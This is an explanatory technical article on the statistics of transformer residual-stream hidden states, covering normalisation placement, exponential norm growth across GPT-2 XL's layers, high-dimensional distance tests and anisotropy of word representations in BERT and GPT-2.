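# The typical distribution of transformer residual-stream activations

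## Hidden states, normalisation and what counts as typical

A transformer language model turns each piece of text, called a token, into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and uses the result to predict the next token. Between layers, each token has exactly one vector, usually a few thousand numbers long. Researchers call a token's vector after a given layer its hidden state, and the sequence of these vectors across layers the residual stream.

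Hidden states are spread unevenly through their space. On ordinary text, their norm grows with depth, the hidden states of unrelated words point in similar directions, a few coordinates are large almost everywhere, and a handful of positions carry values about a thousand times the usual size. These regularities matter to engineers who compress models, but they matter more to researchers who edit hidden states to find out how a model works. When these researchers replace a hidden state with an invented vector, they want to know whether the model ever produces anything like it.

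### From tokens to hidden states

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A lookup table then maps each token to a starting vector, its embedding, with d entries. In Llama 2 7B, d is 4,096.

The layers follow the embedding, and each has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over only that token and the earlier ones, then uses them to take a weighted average of transformed copies of their vectors. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It maps the vector to a larger width, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to d entries. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and so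 64 blocks.

No block replaces the vector it works on. As Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out for the Llama family, each block computes an output from a rescaled copy of the hidden state and adds that output to the original:

h_next = h + F(RMSNorm(h))

Here F is the attention block or the feed-forward block. For attention, F also takes the rescaled hidden states of the earlier tokens as input. Applying the rule repeatedly shows that a hidden state is the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. If an early block adds a very large number, that number stays in the sum until a later block adds its negative.

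RMSNorm is the rescaling step. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper form of the older LayerNorm. It divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries, then multiplies by a learned gain g:

RMS(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) / d)

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · hᵢ / RMS(h)

LayerNorm first subtracts the mean m of the entries, divides by their standard deviation s, and adds a learned offset b at the end:

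LayerNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · (hᵢ − m) / s + bᵢ

Without the gain, every output of RMSNorm has a norm (Euclidean length) of √d, which is 64 when d is 4,096, so the outputs all lie on one sphere. The gain stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid around the origin, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves.

Doubling a hidden state therefore doesn't change the next block's normalised input. The length still matters because the block adds the same output to a vector twice as long, which changes its direction only about half as much.

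Steering, the practice of adding a chosen direction to hidden states to change a model's behaviour, provides some evidence of this. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, rotated hidden states towards directions for concepts such as truthfulness or sentiment in seven models, and then changed only the length. At the strongest rotation, making the vector 20% longer gave the lowest perplexity (the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text) in every test split, with a 1.8-fold reduction in the best case, while the effect on the concept barely changed. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that a longer vector has more room for other information. The update rule suggests a simpler explanation, at least for the Llama and Qwen models. Normalisation gives the next block the same input whatever the vector's length, so the whole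 effect must come from adding later blocks' outputs to a longer vector, which makes their relative contribution smaller.

### Where the normalisation sits

The rule above is the pre-norm design. Two other placements of normalisation are in use, and they produce hidden states of quite different sizes. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models of all three kinds, with up to 3.2 billion parameters, and tracked the variance of the hidden states. The last column gives the pattern they report.

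| Placement | Update | Variance of hidden states with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | h_next = Norm(h + F(h)) | Mostly constant |
| Pre-norm | h_next = h + F(Norm(h)) | Exponential growth |
| Sandwich | h_next = h + Norm(F(Norm(h))) | Roughly linear growth |

The original transformer of 2017 and BERT, Google's text-encoding model, are post-norm, meaning that they normalise after the addition. Each block therefore ends by rescaling the hidden state to a standard size, which prevents steady growth. A pre-norm model never rescales the stream itself. Sandwich normalisation doesn't either, but it fixes the size of each addition, so the variance rises by about the same amount at every block.

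*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) estimates the size of hidden states in an untrained network, under simplifying assumptions such as uniform attention weights. In a pre-norm network, the expected squared norm at layer l lies between (1 + l/2)d and (1 + 3l/2)d. With d = 4,096, the norm at layer 32 is therefore about 264 to 448, compared with 64 in a post-norm network. Kim and colleagues followed a model of 1.5 billion parameters through its first 6.3 billion training tokens and found that the norm's growth with depth in the pre-norm version changed from roughly linear to exponential.

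Engineers chose pre-norm because of how it trains, and its odd activation statistics are a side effect. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, estimate that in a standard post-norm network the training signal along the direct path shrinks by a factor of about √2 at each block, which leaves about one part in four billion after 64 blocks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared hundreds of training configurations at 4 to 134 million parameters and also found post-norm harder to tune throughout. GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA are all pre-norm, while Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 also normalise the outputs of their blocks. Pre-norm may not remain the standard choice, since Chen and Wei report stable training at more than 1,000 layers in a post-norm network after giving its direct path a much larger weight. Llama and GPT-2 are pre-norm models, and there is no reason to assume that measurements on them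 carry over to models that place normalisation differently.

### The reference distribution

A vector is typical or atypical only relative to some collection of vectors. To get the natural collection, we fix a model, a layer, a corpus and a rule for choosing positions. Then we repeatedly draw a text and a position at random, run the model and record the hidden state. This gives the reference distribution, which depends on all four choices.

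Even a statistic as crude as the norm depends on the model. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the coefficient of variation of the norm (its standard deviation divided by its mean) at the last token of each prompt. The norms were fairly uniform from the middle layers on in Llama and Qwen models, but varied much more at most layers in Gemma. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to Gemma's "post-norm" architecture, although Gemma 2, the version they tested, has the sandwich design.

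The scale and spread of activations differ between layers. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports that, excluding token embeddings, the smallest vector to reach any normalisation step in Qwen2.5-0.5B occurs just after the first attention block and has a root mean square of 0.012. Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms vary least after the last layer.

That last finding shows why "layer" needs an exact definition. Hugging Face's transformers library, which many researchers use to extract hidden states, returns a list with one item per layer. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), in the library's Qwen2 and Llama code every item is a raw hidden state except the last, which has already gone through the final RMSNorm. Norms measured on that last item will be nearly equal, more or less by construction. "Last-layer"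 figures from two papers may therefore describe different vectors, which is worth checking before comparing them.

Position makes the largest difference because of the first token, where the massive activations discussed in later sections usually occur. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that hidden states at the first position generally have a norm more than ten times that of other positions, except in the early layers and the final layer of GPT-2 small. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) finds that the first token's norm in GPT-2 Medium jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. The other positions also differ from one another. The 2024 study's sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions, did worse on later tokens, perhaps because later hidden states hold more information.

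There is no standard corpus. Kim and colleagues used 1,000 samples from Wikitext, a set of Wikipedia articles. The GPT-2 Medium measurements come from 1,000 sequences of mixed web and book text, and other experiments use ten-token snippets of old books. The choice matters because a vector that is unusual for encyclopaedia prose may be typical for computer code.

### Four meanings of "off-distribution"

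Even with a reference distribution, "off-distribution" can mean any of four things, and a vector can be off-distribution in one sense but not the others.

Statisticians usually call a new hidden state atypical if it has low density under a distribution, often a Gaussian, fitted to the reference hidden states. The result depends on the fit as much as on the vector. A poor fit will assign very low density to hidden states that the model produces routinely.

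A hidden state can also be atypical because the text is unusual, such as a page of random characters or a language that was rare in the training data. In this case the model produces the hidden state itself, by its ordinary computation.

A much stronger claim is that no text produces the vector. This is true of almost every vector, because the number of texts is finite and vectors form a continuum. Even if each entry is a 16-bit number, the possible vectors outnumber the texts that fit in Llama 2 7B's 4,096-token window by a factor of about 2 to the power 4,200. The claim is therefore close to useless, and it is better to ask how far the vector is from the nearest one that some text produces. That is hard to answer because it requires a search over texts.

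At the first position, it is feasible to list every possible hidden state. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) point out in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that the first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state at every layer is a fixed function of that token. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 therefore has at most 32,000 possible hidden states per layer at that position, and only one if the software always puts the same start marker first. By position 20, there are far too many possible states to list.

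The remaining meaning is that the later layers process the vector abnormally. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested how later layers respond to vectors between two real ones. They took the last-token hidden states A and B of two prompts after the first layer, replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the model's final hidden state moved. They ran this on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

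In the trained models, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. In untrained models, it moved almost in a straight line from one end to the other. The jump was sharper in larger models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, though Gemma was an exception.

Presumably no text produces most of those mixtures. Yet over much of the path the model gave nearly the same output as it gives for a real hidden state, so a state that no text produces is not necessarily processed abnormally. The definition of abnormal is a separate choice, and the sharpness of the jump is one of many possible criteria.

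### Distance scores

Most tests for off-distribution vectors start from the mean and covariance of a set of reference hidden states. The mean μ is the average of the states, entry by entry. The covariance Σ is a d × d table whose entry in row i and column j is the average of (hᵢ − μᵢ)(hⱼ − μⱼ) over the reference states h. The diagonal entries are the variances of each coordinate, and the other entries show which coordinates rise and fall together. For d = 4,096, the table has about 8.4 million distinct numbers. With 4,096 reference states or fewer, it has no inverse, so experimenters add a small constant to the diagonal, which will influence the test scores.

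The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is their dot product divided by the product of their norms, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and it does not depend on their lengths. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.016 in magnitude, so an average of 0.1 between unrelated tokens would be far more than chance would produce.

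Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from a vector to the closest stored reference state, or to the k-th closest. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it depends on the number of stored states.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector lies from the mean, in units of the data's own spread:

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

To compute the distance D, we first find the perpendicular directions along which the reference states vary without correlation. We then express h − μ in those directions, divide each component by the standard deviation along its direction, and take the length of the result. A displacement of 10 is therefore only 0.2 standard deviations along a direction where the standard deviation is 50, but 20 standard deviations where it is 0.5. If the reference states follow a Gaussian, the density is proportional to exp(−D²/2), so vectors with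 a larger D are rarer.

### A Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions

Intuitions about distance from the mean come from one dimension and are badly misleading in 4,096. Suppose hidden states followed a Gaussian exactly. After the division by standard deviations, D² is a sum of 4,096 independent terms, each the square of a standard normal variable, with mean 1 and variance 2. The sum therefore has mean 4,096 and variance 8,192, or a standard deviation of about 90.5. This puts D near 64, with a standard deviation of about 90.5 / (2 × 64) ≈ 0.7. Nearly every vector therefore has a D between 62 and 66 and lies in a thin shell around the mean.

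A vector exactly at the mean has D = 0, some 90 standard deviations below a typical value. Density is highest at the mean, but no sample ever lands near it because the volume near the centre is so small compared with the volume at radius 64. Mean ablation, a common experiment, replaces part of a hidden state with its average over many texts. Replacing the whole vector sets the hidden state to this mean, where no sample would land.

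The usual threshold of three standard deviations from the mean also fails in high dimensions. It flags about 0.3% of normal samples in one dimension, but in 4,096 dimensions the equivalent rule, "D above 3", flags virtually every normal sample and does not flag the mean. A sensible test needs a lower limit on D as well as an upper one.

Nearest-neighbour distance has the same problem. Two independent samples from this Gaussian lie about 90 apart, and even with a million stored samples, the closest one to a fresh sample would be about 86 away. The closest one to the mean would be only about 61 away, so the mean would score as closer to the data than any genuine sample.

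Mixtures of two hidden states also fall inside the shell. The midpoint of two independent samples has a D of about 45, more than 26 standard deviations too low. For a Gaussian centred on zero, the midpoint keeps only 71% of the samples' length. It would keep about 97% if the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.9. Whether mixtures of real hidden states have a realistic length therefore depends on how closely those states align in direction. Janiak and colleagues suggest that most of their mixtures stay close to the sphere on which real hidden states lie because the space has so many dimensions. That reasoning fails for a Gaussian centred on zero, so the number of dimensions is not enough to explain it.

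The Mahalanobis distance D can also fail in the opposite way, barely changing after an extreme edit. Moving a sample ten standard deviations along a single direction would make it an obvious outlier in one dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, the same move raises the expected D² from 4,096 to 4,196 and D from 64 to about 64.8, roughly one standard deviation above average.

Real hidden states are not Gaussian. The average of D² still equals the number of dimensions for any distribution, if D uses that distribution's own mean and covariance. But the narrow spread of 0.7 no longer holds, because it relies on thousands of independent contributions, and a few coordinates with occasional huge values can widen it a lot. Xiong and colleagues checked the raw norms in untrained networks and found a looser concentration, with at least 87.5% of squared norms no more than 10% above their average.

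Including the first token of each text can greatly change what counts as typical. For example, suppose ordinary tokens again follow a Gaussian centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Each text has 512 tokens, and the first always has the same hidden state, with a norm of 640, ten times that of the rest. These first tokens make up only 0.2% of the data, but including them raises the variance along their direction from 1 to about 800, and the standard deviation to about 28. The push of ten units, if it is in that direction, is then only about a third of a standard deviation.

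## Growing vector length across the layers of GPT-2 XL

The norm is the simplest statistic of a hidden state, and in pre-norm models its typical value depends heavily on the layer. The most detailed measurements come from GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers and 1,600 entries per hidden state.

In 2023, two interpretability researchers had GPT-4 write dozens of texts resembling GPT-2's training data, added a few of their own, and recorded the residual stream's norm at every layer and position. They found that the norm grew by a factor of about 1.045 per layer, excluding the first position. The curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic plot from layer 5 to layer 41, so the growth there is exponential.

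Over all 48 layers, this rate would compound to 1.045⁴⁸, or about 8.3. The straight stretch alone accounts for a factor of about 4.9.

The same researchers plotted the norm in other open models. In most, it grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. But it grew faster than exponentially in GPT-2 small and its compressed version, DistilGPT2, and it fell towards the final layers in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

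### How fast a sum of vectors should grow

When a block adds an output f to a hidden state h, the new length follows from

‖h + f‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·f + ‖f‖²

If the outputs are independent random vectors, the middle term is zero on average. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) analyzes this case with outputs of length 1. After L layers the expected squared norm is L, so the norm is about √L.

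For GPT-2 XL, the shape of the growth curve is a much better test of the square-root model than the total growth. If the embedding is as long as one layer's output, the model predicts that 48 further layers will lengthen the vector by a factor of √49 = 7, which isn't far from the observed 8.3. But between layers 5 and 41 it predicts a factor of about 2.9, compared with the observed 4.9, and it predicts that growth will slow to about 1.3% per layer by layer 40.

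Alignment between the outputs and the existing hidden state speeds up growth, but doesn't make it exponential if the outputs stay the same size.

| Outputs added by successive layers | Norm after l layers | Newest output relative to the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length, perpendicular to the stream | Proportional to √l | Shrinks as 1/√l |
| Equal length, parallel to the stream | Proportional to l | Shrinks as 1/l |
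| Constant fraction of the current norm, at a constant angle | Exponential | Constant |

GPT-2 XL fits the last row over most of its depth. To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, a layer must add a vector 4.5% as long as the hidden state if the two are parallel, or about 30% as long if they are perpendicular. The 2023 researchers found that outputs of the observed sizes would produce far too little growth if they were perpendicular to the hidden state and far too much if they were parallel, so the real outputs lie somewhere between. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also reports a correlation between blocks' inputs and outputs, though its variance derivation leaves this correlation out.

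### Where the larger outputs come from

LayerNorm normalises each block's input, so a block's output doesn't automatically grow with the residual stream. Either later layers have larger weights, or the normalised input changes with depth in a way that produces larger outputs.

The researchers found evidence that larger weights in later layers contribute to the growth. For each of the 25 attention heads in a layer, they multiplied together the two matrices that determine what the head adds to the stream. The size of the product grew with depth at roughly the same rate as the real attention outputs. They also fed random vectors, normalised to mean 0 and variance 1, into every feed-forward block. From layer 30 to layer 43, the outputs grew at the same rate as the real feed-forward outputs, even though the inputs did not depend on the layer.

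The match is incomplete. For random inputs, the attention heads' summed output was about five times as long as the real attention output. In the feed-forward blocks, no single weight matrix grew at the expected rate. But the share of active units in these blocks rose exponentially between about layers 5 and 20, which seems to account for part of the growth.

The measured weights included LayerNorm's learned gains, and later work suggests that these gains in particular may contribute to the growth. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, examined 16 open models and found that the gains of the feed-forward blocks' normalisation grow with depth in most of them, including Llama, Mistral and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, but show no clear trend in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B. The gains before attention blocks also show no clear trend. Ordinary weights may contribute too. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025)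 reports that average weight norms tend to rise with depth in several open mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their feed-forward weights for each token.

### Hard to cancel, easy to outweigh

The researchers' preferred explanation for why training would favour this growth is that it is easier for a model to outweigh old information than to delete it. To delete a vector v from the stream, a block would have to add −v, but the block reads only a normalised copy of the stream, which doesn't preserve v's length. Adding new content at a larger scale shrinks the old content's relative size without having to delete it. At 4.5% growth per layer, a contribution that nothing renews loses half its relative size about every 16 layers.

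The first position provides some support. In GPT-2 XL, it always held the same end-of-text marker, and its norm rose steeply in the first layers, then departed from the exponential curve. Padding tokens also had irregular curves. The researchers point out that these hidden states are almost the same in every text, so the model can learn their lengths in advance and cancel what it no longer needs.

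However, ordinary tokens may also be predictable enough for cancellation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured norms in seven models, using 40 prompts each, and found them tightly concentrated. Among the instruction-tuned models in its fit, the relative spread fell roughly as 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in the vector. If the norm at a given layer varies by only a few per cent, a block could add −v with an error of only a few per cent. The falling norms in the EleutherAI models also suggest that cancellation is possible, although one commenter noted that the norms fall in the last two layers and suspected that those models' different vocabulary was responsible.

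Other commenters objected that the weight measurements explain how the norm grows but not why, and the researchers agreed that their explanation of why was a guess. They had also argued that growth must be useful because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages it. They later added that developers often exempt normalisation gains from the penalty, which greatly weakens that argument. Growth could also be a by-product of the way training signals pass through many layers. One commenter simulated a version of this idea but conceded that the simulated curve wasn't exponential.

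### Multiplying a hidden state by a constant

Suppose we multiply one token's hidden state by a positive number c. Normalisation removes c, so the next block produces the same output as before, and the new state is

c·h + F(Norm(h)) = c · (h + F(Norm(h)) / c)

The bracket contains the original state plus the block's output divided by c. The c in front disappears at the next normalisation, and the same step then applies to every later block. Multiplying a hidden state by c therefore has exactly the same effect on the predictions as dividing by c everything that later blocks add at that position. (Real implementations add a tiny constant inside the normalisation, so this fails for extremely short vectors.)

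A block output that is perpendicular to the hidden state and 30% as long turns the hidden state by about 17 degrees. If we double the hidden state first, the same output turns it by only 9 degrees, and if we halve it, by 31. If we multiply the hidden state by a very large c, later blocks can hardly change its direction, and the model predicts from the state as it stands. When c is very small, the next block's output makes up most of the new state.

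A steering vector of fixed length is about one-fifth as large relative to the residual stream at layer 41 of GPT-2 XL as it is at layer 5.

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-style models with 130 million parameters and inserted a factor of 1/√l, where l is the layer number, at various places. The results illustrate the difference between rescaling a block's input and rescaling the stream. Inserting the factor just before the normalisation, where it should mathematically have no effect, barely changed perplexity, from 26.73 to 26.97. Training failed when the factor came after the addition, where it shrinks the stream itself, and perplexity was 1,358. This intervention is drastic because the factors multiply, and if each of 12 layers applies its factor once, the embedding's contribution shrinks about 22,000-fold.

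These models were trained with the factor in place, so the experiment doesn't show how adding it would affect a finished model. Aparin and Gaintseva came closer to testing this by lengthening steered hidden states by 20%, which, by the algebra above, amounts to dividing all later outputs by 1.2.

A commenter on the 2023 work proposed a gentler change, multiplying the old hidden state by 1/1.045 at every layer. The modified model could make exactly the same predictions as GPT-2 XL without the steady growth, provided its later blocks produced correspondingly smaller outputs. The exponential growth therefore depends partly on the scale each layer uses to represent its state.

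### Dropping the early contributions

If early contributions fade, late layers might work without them. One of the two researchers proposed testing this by truncating the stream so that each block receives only the sum of what the k layers before it added, and another researcher ran the test on GPT-2 XL. With a very small k, the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose from the normal 3.14 to nearly 9. The loss fell most steeply as k increased from 10 to 25, then approached the normal value. GPT-2 small seemed to have too few layers to show a clear cut-off.

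This is less surprising given the norm figures. With norm growth of 4.5% per layer, the part that truncation removes is still 64% as long as the full hidden state when k is 10, and 33% when k is 25. Early content shrinks slowly relative to the full hidden state, and the model may still use it long after newer content exceeds it in length.

The experiment is also confounded because truncation with k at 25 doesn't affect the first 25 layers, so part of the recovery reflects how much of the network is running normally. Truncating only from layer 20 onwards would fix this for k up to 20, but it couldn't measure how far back the earlier layers read.

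Sun and colleagues instead removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For many layers beyond the 18th, the removal did little damage. In BERT-Large, which is post-norm, removing late layers did the most harm. They attribute the difference to the growing variance in pre-norm models, which they argue makes each late layer's output almost a copy of its input.

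Exponential growth isn't enough to support this argument. As the table above shows, steady exponential growth requires every layer to add a constant share of the total, so late outputs don't shrink relative to the stream. The angles measured in the paper are better evidence. They shrink with depth and are close to zero across the last third of LLaMA2-13B. If the norm is still rising there, the late layers must be adding vectors mostly parallel to the stream, which lengthen the hidden state without turning it. The paper's theory doesn't establish exponential growth either. It places the growth of the variance between linear and exponential, and the recursion behind it gives roughly quadratic growth if we treat it as an exact equation.

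### Designs that limit the growth

Sun and colleagues' remedy is LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalisation's output by 1/√l, where l is the layer's number, so that deeper blocks receive smaller inputs and produce smaller outputs. In the 130-million-parameter model, it reduced the final layer's variance from as much as 175 to about 25. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 17.02 to 15.71.

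Sandwich normalisation directly limits the size of each output. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves that the variance then grows at most quadratically, which is a looser limit than the roughly linear growth that Kim and colleagues reported. The two results are compatible because variance grows linearly when the outputs are uncorrelated and quadratically when they are parallel. In Kim and colleagues' largest models, the design lowered the loss from 3.20 to 3.11. A later section covers its relation to massive activations. The size of the outputs can still change during training because the output normalisation has a learned gain. Srivastava and Kanan found that this gain grows with depth in the feed-forward blocks of Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B.

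Other designs change the addition itself. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the developers of the Kimi models call the shrinking share of each layer "dilution" and replace the plain sum with Attention Residuals. In the version in *Depth Memory* (2026), each layer reads a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs. The weights depend on how well each earlier output matches a vector that the layer has learned. Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, the average is never longer than the longest vector in it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) keeps the sum but adds controlled, perpendicular updates, which made the norm about 120 times smaller in one model. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) replaces the normalisation with a bounded function and proves that, under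 certain settings, this gives a lower output variance than LayerNorm Scaling.

Better results from these designs don't prove that large norms are harmful. Srivastava and Kanan's method shrinks what each block reads and enlarges what it adds. With this method, a pre-norm model of 1.3 billion parameters ended with four times the usual variance and 14 times the variance under LayerNorm Scaling. Yet the method had the lowest loss of the five they compared at every model size, and in a separate test its loss fell almost continuously as depth increased to 512 layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no discernible benefit of LayerNorm Scaling on three measures of how much a model uses its later layers. The balance between old and new content probably matters more than the total length, as the rescaling algebra also suggests.

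### Whether current models grow exponentially

The norm still often grows greatly with depth, but it does not generally grow at a steady exponential rate. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found that in Pythia-410m the first and last layers change the norm a great deal and the middle layers change it very little. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) describes two stages in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. When these models reason at length before answering, the norm rises sharply in roughly the last quarter of the layers.

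Published growth rates need careful reading. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the norm grows by a factor of 1.111 per layer in GPT-2 small, 1.077 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.326 in Qwen3-8B-Base. Over the analysed range, the total growth factors are 4.3, 1.5 and 4.4. A steady rate of 1.326 over Qwen3-8B's 36 layers would multiply the norm by about 26,000, so it can't describe the whole model. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) claims exponential growth across models and reports a rise from 9.26 to 941.86 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, but it assigns the second figure to layer 31, and the model has only 16 layers. Its derivation also assumes that outputs are aligned with the stream, but then uses the formula for perpendicular outputs.

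Gemma 2's smaller total growth is consistent with its sandwich design, though one model is weak evidence. Outsiders can't measure hidden states in the leading closed models.

### The norm as a test

A norm check compares a vector's length with the lengths of real hidden states. It can reveal a state shortened by averaging, a steering vector with too large a coefficient, or a hidden state inserted at the wrong depth. In GPT-2 XL, a state moved from layer 20 to layer 30 would be about 36% too short. A shift of one layer changes the expected length by only 4%, which is probably too little to detect.

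A vector's length must be compared with lengths from the same model and layer. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured norms at five layers in each of three models. Between the first and last of these layers, the mean norm grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. At each layer, the mean norm was 4.8 to 20.1 times larger in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama, so a threshold from one model would not work in another.

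The first position and padding tokens each need their own reference lengths. The Qwen3 results suggest that the kind of text also affects length. TransformerLens, a popular library for studying hidden states, can change the lengths too, because by default it rewrites the weights of models with LayerNorm so that every hidden state has a mean of zero. This leaves the predictions unchanged.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a vector is typical, because the norm contains no information about direction. The random vectors in the GPT-2 XL experiment had exactly the length that normalisation gives a real input before the learned gains are applied, but they activated about four times as many feed-forward units as real hidden states did. Rescaling a vector to a typical length for its layer and position does not correct any error in its direction.

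## High cosine similarity between unrelated words in BERT and GPT-2

Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.036 in magnitude, but the hidden states of unrelated words often have a similarity above 0.5. Researchers call this anisotropy and usually measure it as the average cosine similarity over random pairs of tokens.

### Random word pairs in three models

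Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the 12-layer, 768-dimensional versions of BERT and GPT-2 with ELMo, an older model that uses recurrent networks instead of attention. The sentences came from the SemEval textual similarity contests, where the same words appear in many different sentences. Ethayarajh kept only words with at least five different contexts, randomly sampled 1,000 occurrences for each layer, and averaged the cosine similarity between their vectors.

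In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 at layer 12. Higher layers were also generally more anisotropic in BERT and ELMo, although BERT's second-to-last layer scored well above its last. The one exception was ELMo's input layer, which computes a fixed vector from a word's spelling without using context. Ethayarajh concluded that hidden states occupy a narrow cone, and that this is inherent to fitting a word's vector to its context, or at least a by-product of it.

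The high average cosine between unrelated words changes how we should interpret any other cosine. Suppose the same word has hidden states with a cosine of 0.95 in two different sentences. If unrelated words average 0.99, the word's two hidden states are less alike than those of unrelated words typically are, so the 0.95 doesn't show that context hardly matters. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random pairs of words from every similarity, separately for each layer. After this correction, the hidden states of words from the same sentence in GPT-2 were no more alike than those of random words.

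### Splitting the cosine by dimension

The picture of a cone suggests that the whole space takes part. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, checked this by writing the cosine as a sum with one term per dimension:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Each term is the contribution of dimension i, and averaging it over random pairs gives that dimension's share of the anisotropy. If all 768 dimensions contributed equally, each share would be 0.13%. Timkey and van Schijndel ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through four transformers and sampled 500,000 pairs. RoBERTa and XLNet, in the table below, are later relatives of BERT.

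| Model and layer | Average cosine | Largest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Three dimensions or fewer account for most of the average in every row. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older models that give each word one fixed vector, averaged only 0.10 to 0.13 and had no dominant dimension. (The jump at GPT-2's layer 12 may owe something to the final LayerNorm, which Hugging Face's library applies before it returns the last item.)

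A single dimension with a large constant value can give otherwise unrelated vectors a high cosine similarity. In a made-up example, each vector has 768 entries, of which one is always 100 and the other 767 are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product of two such vectors is 10,000 plus 767 random products that nearly cancel, and the squared length of each vector is about 10,000 + 767. The average cosine is therefore about 10,000 / 10,767, or 0.93, and nearly every pair falls within 0.01 of it.

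Two related vectors with a cosine of 0.5 over the other 767 dimensions have a full cosine of about 0.964. Because of the constant, the full cosine ranges only from 0.93 for unrelated vectors to 1 for identical ones.

In this example, the constant raises all the scores without changing their order much. In real models, the large dimensions also vary from token to token, so a few of them mostly determine which pairs count as similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel dropped a single dimension from BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones. When they dropped three dimensions from GPT-2's layer 12, the new cosines explained 23%.

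Their remedy was standardisation. For each dimension, we subtract its mean over the corpus and divide by its standard deviation:

zᵢ = (hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Standardisation resembles the Mahalanobis distance, except that it ignores correlations between dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the resulting cosines with human ratings of word similarity. Standardisation improved the agreement everywhere except in BERT's early layers, and late layers then matched the ratings about as well as middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions vary so much that they still dominate the cosine.

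Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that anisotropy is an artefact of the cosine's sensitivity to a few dimensions and "not a global property" of the space. They report that removing five dimensions brings the average cosine similarity to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model. This can't be true of GPT-2's embedding layer. The average there is 0.484 in their own figures, and no dimension contributes more than 5.4% of it, so removing five would leave at least 0.36. Even an average of 0.25 is well above zero, the value expected for vectors with no preferred direction.

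### Anisotropy without a dominant dimension

A better test of the claim is a model that is anisotropic but has no outlier dimensions. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) reported in *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* that multilingual BERT is such a model. It has the same architecture as BERT but was trained on 104 languages. Using last-layer hidden states on Wikipedia text in six languages, they found average cosines between 0.24 and 0.27, compared with 0.34 for English BERT.

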